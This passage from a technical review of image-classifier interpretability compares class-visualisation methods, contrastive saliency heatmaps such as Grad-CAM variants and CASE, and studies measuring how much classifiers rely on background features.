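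The main class visualisations do not use this weighting. Görgün and colleagues use it for neurons inside the network and tried it on classes only in an extra experiment, where the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shrank to the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe a trade-off between an image of the whole mushroom, which people can interpret easily, and one that is more faithful to the classifier's reasoning. The weighting also does not compare a class with its rivals. ImageNet has a separate class for "bolete", another mushroom with a cap, and a cap can be relevant to both scores.

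#### What the recognition tests measure

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with two main alternatives, DeepInversion and MACO. DeepInversion raises the class score while matching summary statistics of the network's features. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural photographs, and optimises only how the waves line up.

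For each method, Görgün and colleagues generated three images for every ImageNet class from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, and recorded how often it picked the right class name from the 1,000 options. They also recorded how often ResNet-50 predicted the intended class.

| Images | CLIP names the class | ResNet-50 predicts the class |
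|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, correctly classified | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | 100% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 29.4% |

By this measure, VITAL's images are almost as recognisable as photographs. They scored slightly higher when any of CLIP's top five labels could count as correct, at 92.6% against 92.2%. But the test can't establish that an image is discriminative, because the photographs in the first row score about as well and were made without ResNet-50. CLIP can recognise a shark in the sea as a shark, and the water doesn't lower the score even if ResNet-50 associates water with dozens of classes or ignores it.

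CLIP may also assign the right class for the wrong reason. Augustin and colleagues found that one version of it labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". CLIP might still give a top score to a visualisation that showed only the things that usually appear with an object.

The last column of the table is more relevant to whether the images show what sets a class apart, because the classifier predicts a class only when it outscores the others. MACO maximised the logit, yet ResNet-50 predicted the intended class for fewer than a third of its images. This fits the earlier argument that a high logit does not show that the classifier favours a class. One MACO image for "Maltese dog" received a probability of 0.41 for "silky terrier" and 0.20 for "coral reef". Görgün and colleagues attribute such errors to irrelevant features in the images.

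However, MACO's low scores may depend on the settings. When Görgün and colleagues generated larger MACO images, ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%. But Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO images made from a later version of ResNet. So it's hard to say how large VITAL's advantage over MACO is. We also can't learn much about individual features from a high score in this column, since an image can contain plenty of shared background and still have enough specific evidence for the classifier to choose the right class.

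Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people. In the first part, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each visualisation reflected it. In the second, they compared visualisations of neurons inside the network with photographs that strongly activated those neurons. In the third, they described a class visualisation in their own words without seeing the class name, and a language model measured how close each description was to the name.

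VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. Even at the fifth percentile, its similarity was close to 0.5, against about 0.25 for the others. This is good evidence that people can tell what VITAL's images depict. Participants were not asked which parts of an image the classifier uses, so the results don't show that they can identify those parts.

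A second study, with 42 people, came closer to that question. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which copy would activate a neuron more strongly. For class neurons, they were right every time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 93% of the time with MACO, and 90% with an older method. But the class-neuron test covered only four classes, and Görgün and colleagues do not report results for people who saw no visualisation. Someone who recognises the class from the image could often answer correctly by choosing the copy where the object is still visible.

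#### Backgrounds from the reference photographs

The choice of reference photographs matters a great deal to the result. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding photographs from outside the class to the reference set:

| Photographs added from outside the class | CLIP names the class | ResNet-50 predicts the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 99.8% |
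| 20 | 47.3% | 99.9% |

CLIP recognised fewer and fewer of the images, while ResNet-50's predictions hardly changed. The unrelated photographs therefore altered the images in ways that had little effect on ResNet-50, the classifier the images were meant to explain. If a minority of unrelated photographs can do this, grass that is in most photographs of a class can presumably appear in the visualisation too, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

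Surroundings of this kind are easy to find in ImageNet. Görgün and colleagues used another technique to extract the main concepts that ResNet-50 represents for several classes. The top five for "rabbit" included grass as well as the face, ears and fur. The top five also included grass for "German shepherd" and water for "bear". A useful check would be to visualise "rabbit" twice, once with reference photographs of rabbits on grass and once with reference photographs of rabbits indoors. If grass appeared only in the first visualisation, it would most likely come from the reference photographs.

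### Optimising words instead of pixels

Carnemolla and colleagues optimise a text prompt instead of an image. The prompt starts as a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills in the blanks. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The program then adjusts a list of numbers given to BERT with the sentence, so that BERT's next words are more likely to lead to a high score. Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through the choice of words, even though words are discrete.

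The gradients that reached BERT were too small to work well by themselves, so the program also stores the word with the best average score so far for each blank and trains BERT to predict it. Without this extra objective, prompts with several words mostly failed.

The score for a class is the logarithm of its probability, so rival classes affect it. After the search, the program generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. One instance of the language model GPT-4o mini writes a caption for each image, and another turns the captions into a report on the features that seem to matter and any likely biases.

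#### Waterbirds

DEXTER's clearest result comes from Waterbirds, a dataset with two classes, "waterbird" and "landbird". Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search four times for each class, excluding words they had already found. The search returned no bird names, only "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for "waterbird" and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for "landbird".

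With only two classes, raising the probability of one means favouring it over the other. The words suggest that the background is discriminative for this classifier, in the sense that Addepalli and colleagues ruled out.

The photographs support this reading. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to compare the words with the training photographs and sorted the photographs into four groups, such as waterbirds on land. They then retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.0%. The same retraining method with the true group labels reached 89.9% on the worst group. Sorting by the words therefore divided the data in a way that mattered to the classifier. Waterbirds is an easy case, though, because its designers built in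 a single strong link between background and label.

#### Salient ImageNet

The results for ImageNet are harder to interpret. Carnemolla and colleagues used Salient ImageNet, which labels the neurons most important for each class as responding either to the object ("core") or to something else ("spurious"). They chose 15 classes whose top five neurons were all core and 15 whose top five were all spurious. For each class, they generated 100 images from the final prompt and counted how many of them a version of ResNet-50 assigned to that class. They did the same with other kinds of prompt, including captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier method that optimises a prompt made of numbers instead of words.

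| Prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4% | 43.1% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5% | 41.2% |
| DiffExplainer caption | 47.7% | 33.2% |
| DEXTER | 87.9% | 63.0% |

For the core classes, DEXTER's search adds only 1.5 percentage points to what the class name achieves alone, because Stable Diffusion can already draw a tiger that the classifier recognises. For the spurious classes, the search adds about 20 points. Results varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of about 31 points for DEXTER on the spurious classes, but this is still some evidence that words beyond the class name matter more when a classifier responds to context.

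In a separate study, 100 people compared generated images with the regions that heatmaps highlighted in real photographs. They tended to find DEXTER's images similar to those regions in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's images similar in shape, colour or texture. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The study tests agreement with the heatmaps, so it depends on how well those heatmaps reflect the classifier.

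To test the written reports, Carnemolla and colleagues then extracted visual cues from each one, added them to a prompt with the class name, and generated another 100 images. On average, the share of images that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed the same and three got worse. The one clear failure was "rifle", which fell from 85% to 68% when the prompt mentioned people in dark clothing and sunglasses.

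Some gains were very large. The classifier labelled none of the images for "a picture of a puck" as a puck, but it labelled 79 out of 100 as one when the prompt also mentioned an ice hockey game and players confronting each other. This may mean that the classifier recognises pucks mainly from the game around them. But "puck" is ambiguous on its own, so the generator may not have drawn a hockey puck until the extra words made the meaning clear. "Space bar", which rose from 6% to 57%, has the same problem, since the generator could have drawn a bar in outer space. Counting how many pictures contained the right object would help separate the two explanations.

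The cues also combine several things. The score for "snorkel" images rose from 41% to 94% when the prompt mentioned young people and sharks, but the whole gain may have come from the people in the water. An increase in the score therefore only supports the prompt as a whole, though Carnemolla and colleagues treat it as evidence that a cue is grounded in the classifier.

"Dogsled" raises the opposite difficulty, because the class name alone produced images that the classifier accepted 98% of the time. All five of the class's most important neurons were spurious, and none responded to a sled. Stable Diffusion probably draws dogs and snow whenever someone asks for a dogsled, so the images would already have contained the context the classifier relies on. Adding snow and dog breeds to the prompt raised the score to 100%, but the increase is too small to be good evidence of how much either matters.

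### Separating the classifier from the generator

Fel and colleagues say it is impossible to separate the classifier's contribution from that of a generator used as an image prior. That seems right for a single picture, but some separation is possible by comparing a suitable set of pictures.

Carnemolla and colleagues checked for bias from the language model and the generator by starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final scores were as good as before. In a run for "patio", the chosen word moved from "head" and "book" through "house" and "courtyard" to "terrace" and finally "patio". The search can evidently recover from a bad start. But the test doesn't cover the scenery that Stable Diffusion adds when given the right word.

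The reports on faces show how this could mislead someone. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data in which men were over-represented in the younger group. The report for that group mentioned a slight focus on men, but it also listed possible biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not introduced. The original dataset was balanced across seven demographic groups, so these findings may reflect the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to generate, or what the language model tends to include in a report on bias.

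#### Comparing images with and without the classifier

A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, helps to show what a comparison can achieve. They treat a visualisation as a sample from an adjusted version of the generator's distribution:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of an image without guidance, s(x) is the score that the guidance should raise, β sets the strength of the guidance, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhou and colleagues apply this to features inside a network, but s could also be a class score.

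It follows that the share of images containing some feature F, such as grass, changes by the ratio

q(F) / p(F) = E[exp(β · s) | F] / E[exp(β · s)]

where both averages are over unguided images. If grass appears in 80% of the images both with and without guidance, the ratio is 1, and the guidance has not favoured images with grass. If it rises from 30% to 80%, the images with grass tend to have higher scores. A single visualisation with grass in it is compatible with both.

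Comparing guided images with the wrong unguided images can make a classifier seem to respond to a feature it ignores. Suppose 1% of a generator's images contain a shark, and water appears in 95% of those and 10% of the rest, so about 11% of all images show water. Even if the classifier responds only to the shark, strong guidance will raise the share with water from 11% to about 95%, because nearly every image will contain a shark. Using unguided images from the prompt "a photograph of a shark" for the comparison avoids this mistake, because about 95% of those also show water.

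Augustin and colleagues make this kind of comparison. They start with Stable Diffusion's image for "a photograph of" the class, then adjust the generator's starting noise and its internal representation of the text to optimise a chosen objective. The first image involves no classifier, so its contents come from the generator. Changes made during the optimisation are better evidence about the classifier, although the generator may still add things that usually appear alongside the changed features.

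They also compare two classifiers, f and g, by maximising the difference between the probabilities they give to the same class:

P_f(c) − P_g(c)

The generator is the same for both classifiers, and background that raises the class probability equally in both gives an image no advantage. Comparing a classifier trained to withstand adversarial changes with a standard one produced images that kept the objects' shapes but lost much of their texture, becoming smooth and cartoon-like. The robust classifier still recognised the objects, while the standard one gave the class no confidence. The same method revealed CLIP's errors with waffles and wooden spoons, which were then confirmed on similar real photographs. However, the comparison shows how two classifiers differ, so a background feature that both rely on would cancel out.

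When generation starts from a photograph, the generator's own biases affect the image less. Augustin and colleagues edited a photograph of a fiddler crab by raising or lowering the activation of one neuron while penalising changes to the crab. Raising it added sand, lowering it removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. They found the same with dry grass for "prairie chicken". The animal stays nearly the same in each pair of images, so a better-drawn crab is unlikely to explain the change in confidence. The generator could still have altered something besides the sand, such as the lighting.

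Comparisons like these can identify scenery that the generator added, but they can't recover evidence that it left out. Zhou and colleagues note that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network, and that text prompts leave out whatever is hard to put into words. Making images more realistic can also lower their class scores. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise that made MACO's images more natural, the average logit rose from about 5 to nearly 12, while the images moved further from real photographs. A generator trained on photographs would probably exclude most of those higher-scoring images.

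## How can evidence shared with rival classes be removed?

None of the image-generation methods above compares a class with a specific rival. Heatmaps of photographs have the same weakness, since the heatmap for one class often highlights features that also support similar classes. Researchers have done more to correct this in heatmaps than in generated images.

### "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?"

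*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise explanations, which name no rival class ("Why husky?"), from contrastive ones, which do ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Either kind can concern a single class or a group, as in "Why dog?". In the paper's example, fur texture might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. Someone looking at a heatmap of fur therefore needs to know which question the heatmap answers.

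A class visualisation made by maximising a logit is a pointwise explanation, though people often read it as a contrastive one. The simplest way to make an explanation contrastive is to replace the logit S_c with S_c − S_r, where r is the rival class. This difference determines the odds between the two classes.

### What a heatmap for one class contains

Most of the contrastive heatmaps build on class activation maps, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier keeps a coarse grid of positions, such as 14 by 14, and each channel k has an activation f_k(x, y) at each position. If the network adds up each channel over the grid and passes the totals to a linear last layer, the logit splits exactly into contributions from the positions (leaving out the constant):

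M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y), with S_c = Σ_{x,y} M_c(x, y)

Here w_k^c is the weight of channel k for class c, and M_c is the class activation map. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the round upper part and the "palace" map highlighted the flat lower part.

This only works for networks with that ending. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues extended it to other networks by replacing the weight w_k^c with the average gradient of the logit with respect to channel k. Grad-CAM also sets negative values in the map to zero, which leaves only the positions that support the class. They describe the method as class-discriminative. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" heatmap covers the cat and the "boxer" heatmap covers the dog.

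The evidence for two classes is harder to separate when both fit the same animal than when they fit different animals. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blue grosbeak, a mostly blue songbird. The Grad-CAM heatmap for its class was nearly identical to the one for "grandala", another blue bird, because the classifier had similar weights for the two classes. Both mainly highlighted the blue body.

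Single-class heatmaps are also ambiguous because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Setpal and Liu (2026) prove in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that, when each class's heatmap sums to its logit, adding the same pattern of values to every map leaves every probability unchanged. Two classifiers with identical predictions could therefore have heatmaps that highlight completely different places. Subtracting one class's map from another's cancels the added pattern. Setpal and Liu also show that the differences between a class's map and its rivals' maps determine that class's probability, and that a grid position where these differences are all zero contributes nothing to it. The pixels at that position may still matter, though, because each activation draws on a wide area of the photograph.

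### Subtracting one rival

Zhang and colleagues compute the Grad-CAM weights from a logit difference with an adjustable strength γ:

α_k = α_k^c − γ · α_k^r

The value of γ sets how much of the rival class's evidence is subtracted, from none at 0, which gives ordinary Grad-CAM, to all of it at 1. When the grandala's evidence was subtracted from the blue grosbeak's, the heatmap moved to the wings, where the two birds differ in colour. The method needs no photograph of a grandala, since the classifier already contains the weights for that class. The subtraction has to come before the step that sets negative values to zero. Zhang and colleagues got a noisy result when they subtracted one finished heatmap from another.

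The method's defaults are a γ of 0.6 and an average over three similar classes. In the invented shark classifier, the weights for water and stripes are (2, 1.5) for "tiger shark" and (2, −0.5) for "great white shark". Subtracting 0.6 of the great white's weights leaves (0.8, 1.8), so water falls from 64% of the squared length to 16%. Full subtraction leaves (0, 2), with no water. Partial subtraction keeps more of the object's outline, which can make the heatmap easier to read, but with γ at 0.6 it also keeps 40% of anything common to every logit.

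Heatmaps that compare a class with different rivals can highlight completely different regions and all be correct. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow and black finch, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, but the three most similar classes also have yellow parts. When the siskin was compared with a rival, the heatmap highlighted the wing for the Patagonian sierra finch, the head for the canary, and the back for the bananaquit.

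The same applies to the background. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the subtraction faded the beach behind a bird, which they say happens when the rival class is associated with a similar background. If the rival were a woodland bird, the beach should stay in the heatmap because it would help separate the two classes.

Comparing a class with a whole group takes more care. For questions such as "Why sports car and not other cars?", Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other classes' scores, of which there are nine in their group of cars. If the scores are logits, a shared feature such as wheels that adds 1 to every car's logit would contribute 1 − 9 = −8 to the result, counting heavily against "sports car". Dividing the sum by nine would make the contribution zero, as it should be for a shared feature.

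### Subtracting the average of all rivals

Averaging over all the other classes might seem to avoid the choice of rival. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, tried this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared difference from ordinary Grad-CAM:

| What is subtracted | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
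|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all other logits | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Strongest rival's logit | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Subtracting the average changed almost nothing. This result fits the earlier derivation that the classes' weights average close to zero. It is better evidence than the bird heatmaps mentioned there because it covers 1,000 varied classes and measures the difference.

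Piland and colleagues count the similarity as an advantage because they wanted a replacement for Grad-CAM that would still work after someone had deliberately trained a network to produce misleading heatmaps. They recommend the average of all rivals for that purpose, but their result suggests that it is close to useless for finding what separates similar classes.

An earlier method used a similar average, with a much larger effect. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, started from layer-wise relevance propagation, which VITAL uses to weight activations. They made relevance maps for each photograph's three highest-ranked classes, and one more map for ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The maps were almost identical, because relevance only passes through units that the photograph activates, and these are the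 same whichever class the calculation starts from.

One method constructs an opposite for each class, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra". It spreads the zebra's score equally over all the other classes, propagates it back to the pixels, subtracts the resulting map from the zebra's, and keeps the positive values. In photographs of zebras and elephants together, the original map for either class showed both animals. After the subtraction, each map showed only the animal of its own class.

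The average probably mattered more here because the propagation rule uses only positive weights in most layers. Positive contributions cannot cancel in an average, so the maps for different classes have a large common part for the subtraction to remove. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still looked similar, which is expected because any one similar class makes up only 1/999 of the opposite class in ImageNet. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) adds a small worked example in which the penalty from the other classes eliminates the relevance of the correct unit, and the map assigns relevance to the wrong input.

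### CASE removes a direction

CASE, the method behind the tiger shark example of uniquely discriminative features, avoids diluting the close rivals. Williamson and colleagues first check which three classes the network most often confuses with the target on held-out photographs. For the photograph they want to explain, they compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the activations of a late layer, γ_u, and the average of the three rivals' gradients, γ̄. They then remove the part of the target's gradient that lies along that average:

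γ_u^⊥ = γ_u − (⟨γ_u, γ̄⟩ / (‖γ̄‖² + ε)) · γ̄

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The heatmap is built by multiplying what remains by the activations, adding up the channels, setting negative values to zero and enlarging the result to the photograph's size.

With the great white as the only rival, the dot product of (2, 1.5) and (2, −0.5) is 3.25, and the squared length of the great white's weights is 4.25. The formula therefore subtracts 0.765 times (2, −0.5), which leaves about (0.47, 1.88). Water's share of the squared length falls from 64% to about 6%, compared with 0% for plain subtraction.

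Some water remains because CASE finds what raises the tiger shark's logit without changing the great white's, whereas subtraction finds what raises the tiger shark's logit more than the great white's. Moving the features along (0.47, 1.88) leaves the great white's logit unchanged, since the water adds 0.94 to it and the stripes subtract 0.94. The two methods give similar results in this example. For feature vectors of length 1, the odds of tiger shark against great white are 7.0 to 1 along the CASE direction and 7.4 to 1 along the subtraction direction.

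Projection and subtraction can also give very different results, because projection removes evidence against the rival as well as evidence for it. Suppose every class's weight for water were lower by 2. No probability would change, but the weights would now be (0, 1.5) for the tiger shark and (0, −0.5) for the great white. These point in opposite directions, so CASE would remove everything, including the stripes that separate the two sharks. Subtraction would still give (0, 2). The same would happen in any two-class network whose two weight vectors sum to zero, so CASE seems a poor choice for a two-class problem like Waterbirds.

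Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 heatmaps from their own experiments and found none where the remaining gradient nearly vanished. This rules out blank maps for those networks, all of which had many classes, but it doesn't show how often the projection removed part of the evidence against a rival.

### Do the heatmaps change with the class?

To test class sensitivity, Williamson and colleagues made two heatmaps of each photograph, for the classes that the network ranked first and second. They took the top 5% of pixels in each and measured the overlap. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below half. The comparison included Grad-CAM and four variants that weight the activations differently. They ran it on four ImageNet networks, and on DenseNet they tried two layers:

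| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

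Only CASE passed everywhere. Grad-CAM, the most familiar of these methods, passed only at DenseNet's last convolution.

All the methods passed at the last convolution, but four of the six failed at the normalisation layer just before the classifier's final stage. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse activity. On average, fewer than 20 channels were active per class at the last convolution, against roughly 1,050 at the normalisation layer, and they suggest that the few active channels are highly specific to the class. But the last convolution in a standard DenseNet-201 supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. A heatmap from that layer leaves out most of the evidence, so a pass there is weak evidence about the network's whole decision.

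The test also measures only whether two heatmaps differ. Two random heatmaps would overlap by about 5% and pass easily. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet, even though Williamson and colleagues report that its heatmaps for the two classes often looked identical or were missing. A missing heatmap can't overlap with anything. The test also favours CASE, because the second-ranked class will often be among the rivals whose gradients CASE removes.

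A large overlap between two classes' heatmaps isn't always a fault. Good heatmaps for "tiger shark" and "great white shark" could both highlight the flank, because stripes there support the first class and a plain flank supports the second.

Varying the number of rivals between one and ten made little difference to the overlap. This is consistent with the siskin example, because the two heatmaps could move from the wing to the head and still overlap by the same amount.

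### Why specific features can matter less to confidence

Williamson and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its predicted class fell. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE was statistically indistinguishable from the other methods. On ConvNeXt, it caused a drop of 0.205, significantly more than the roughly 0.17 for both AblationCAM and LayerCAM. On VGG, it did worse than some of the others, with a drop of 0.132 compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for ScoreCAM.

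Williamson and colleagues explain the VGG result by saying that masking shared evidence can lower confidence more than masking evidence specific to the class. The invented sharks show how. Take a photograph with a water value of 1 and a stripes value of 0.3:

| What is masked | Probability of tiger shark | Odds against great white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Water | 0.38 | 1.8 to 1 |
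| Stripes | 0.49 | 1 to 1 |

Masking the water lowers the probability more than masking the stripes does, because "hen" and "pineapple" become plausible, but it doesn't change the odds between the two sharks. Masking the stripes makes the two sharks equally likely. A method based on the largest drop in confidence should therefore highlight the water, while one based on what separates the sharks should highlight the stripes.

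The older relevance maps show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues masked a small patch at each map's strongest point and measured how much the class's activation fell in VGG16. It fell by 0.38 to 0.39 with the contrastive maps and by 0.37 with the ordinary relevance maps. It fell further, by 0.45, with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. In the shark photograph, the relative drop is 0.12 for masking the water and 0.29 for masking the stripes, so it is larger for the feature that separates the sharks. On a dataset of 525 bird species, masking 5% of the pixels produced a relative drop of 0.192 with their method, compared with 0.174 with Grad-CAM. Their method's relative drop was 0.198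 when the only rival was the second-ranked class, and 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM's, when the only rival was the fourth-ranked class. The methods scored almost the same on a standard test that removes more and more pixels and tracks only the target class's probability.

These gains are modest, and the measure favours methods that optimise something close to it. Eriksson and colleagues make the same criticism of Wang and Wang's experiments, which measured changes in probability. It seemed obvious to them that following the gradient of the probability would do better on that measure than following the gradient of the logit. Elisha and colleagues have since proposed separate measures for each type of question in their taxonomy, which at least avoids marking down a contrastive heatmap for leaving out shared evidence.

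### From heatmaps to synthetic images

All of these methods produce heatmaps that mark where the evidence is in an existing photograph, but not what it is. A highlighted wing could matter for its colour, shape or markings. The heatmaps are also coarse. DenseNet's grid has 49 cells, so the top 5% of pixels covers an area of only two or three cells.

A class visualisation that maximised S_c − S_r instead of S_c could directly show the evidence that favours class c over rival class r. Very little published work seems to do this for two classes of the same classifier. The nearest equivalent is an objective used by Augustin and colleagues, which compares two classifiers on the same class. Other methods edit a photograph until the classifier assigns it to a different class. Eriksson and colleagues note that this shows how to turn the image into another class, not why the classifier chose the original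 one.

Some image generators include a weaker contrast. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes classifier guidance for diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the gradient of the log-probability of a chosen class steers the image towards that class. As shown earlier, this gradient compares the class with the rivals that are currently likely, though the comparison fades as the classifier becomes confident. The aim was to make better images, and the classifier was trained specially on noisy pictures.

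Directly contrasting two classes will probably run into two problems. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), raising a class's probability produces meaningful features only if the classifier can withstand adversarial changes. With an ordinary classifier, it makes imperceptible and meaningless changes to the image. I expect maximising the difference between two classes' logits to have the same problem, so it would need a fairly strong image prior. The difference can also rise because the rival's logit falls. If the target is the tiger shark and the rival is the great white shark, the image might fill with things that count against a great white but have nothing to do with tiger sharks. Requiring the target to stay the top-ranked class would limit this.

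Nguyen and colleagues say that using synthetic images to compare networks is an open challenge, partly because each network may need different settings and a prior may suit one network better than another. Comparing two classes within one network should be easier because both images can use the same settings. The prior could still add shared background, such as water around two kinds of shark, that the contrast between the classes does not favour.

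## How much do classifiers rely on the background?

The water in a visualisation of a shark could come from the classifier or from the image prior. To find out whether a classifier uses water at all, researchers edit photographs by hiding the object, or by hiding or replacing the background, and record how the output changes. These experiments do not use class visualisations, so they also provide an independent check on whether visualisations show what a classifier relies on.

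Nearly all the classifiers in these studies rely on the background to some extent. The amount varies with the class and the size of the object. It also varies with the type of edit, because cutting, pasting and masking can themselves cause errors.

### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, to make ImageNet-9. They cut each object out of its photograph and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. The new background came from the same broad class in the version called Mixed-Same, and from a random class in Mixed-Rand.

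A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the Mixed-Same images and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images. The 13.9-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Same probably comes mostly from the cutting and pasting, since the new backgrounds still suited the objects. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on the background by the drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, which they call the BG-gap. It was 6.0 points for this network and up to about 14 for other ImageNet classifiers. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points.

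For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class. This is a worst case, since they searched many backgrounds for each object. They also estimate that a classifier trained on ImageNet-9 needs the background to get about 35% of the images right. That figure counts every image the classifier got right originally but wrong in Mixed-Rand, so it includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

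ImageNet-9 groups all fish into one class, so replacing the pond behind a tench with the sea from a shark photo counts as keeping the same kind of background. The BG-gap therefore measures how far the background separates fish from dogs or vehicles, but it can't show whether the background separates a tench from a goldfish. Xiao and colleagues suspected that a network trained on finer classes might learn to ignore scenery that similar classes share. But when they trained on 144 classes instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. This fits the earlier argument that context shared by a small group of classes stays in their logits.

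The later *Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) used only ImageNet-9 photographs in which the context fills more than 30% of the picture. The gap was 5.8 points for a ResNet-50, 5.6 for a vision transformer and 9.4 for an EfficientNet. Degrading the background with fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 10.0 points for removing or replacing it. Some of that difference must come from cutting out the objects, which the degraded photographs did not require.

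Training on more images does not reliably reduce the gap. According to *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), vision transformers pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, had larger gaps than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone.

### Noise on selected features in Salient ImageNet

While ImageNet-9 treats the background as a single unit, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) looks at separate features. The DEXTER experiments used its labels. Singla and Feizi took a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes and picked the five most important units in its second-to-last layer for each of 232 classes. Crowd workers then viewed photographs with the relevant regions highlighted and judged whether each feature belonged to the main object. They classed 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and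 93 classes had at least one spurious feature.

For each feature, Singla and Feizi took the class's 65 training photographs that activated the feature most strongly and added random noise to the highlighted region. They chose noise because ImageNet networks have not learned to deal with blacked-out areas. If they had blacked out the region, accuracy might have fallen because of the black shape rather than the missing feature.

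The clearest case was "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the unedited photographs. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is fairly lenient, because a class can meet it if just one core feature is redundant. The test also used the photographs where each feature was strongest, so the effect on a typical photograph is probably smaller.

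Singla and Feizi found that noise lowered the accuracy of four standard networks by similar amounts whether it covered core or spurious regions. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) later found that networks are, on average, more sensitive to noise on the foreground than on the background, though some accurate networks showed the reverse on particular images. The results may differ because Singla and Feizi applied noise only where an important feature was active, and much of an ordinary background contains no such feature.

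Singla and Feizi found that some of the spurious features mattered for more than one class. Tree branches mattered for both "titi", a monkey, and "junco", a bird, and food mattered for both "plate" and "ice cream". A classifier can therefore rely on branches to recognise a titi even though branches do little to distinguish it from a junco.

### Splitting a logit by position

Karjauv measures the background's contribution from inside the network. Most modern image classifiers end with a grid of positions, often 7 by 7, each holding a list of feature values h_i. Global average pooling averages these lists over all N positions:

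h̄ = (1/N) Σ_i h_i

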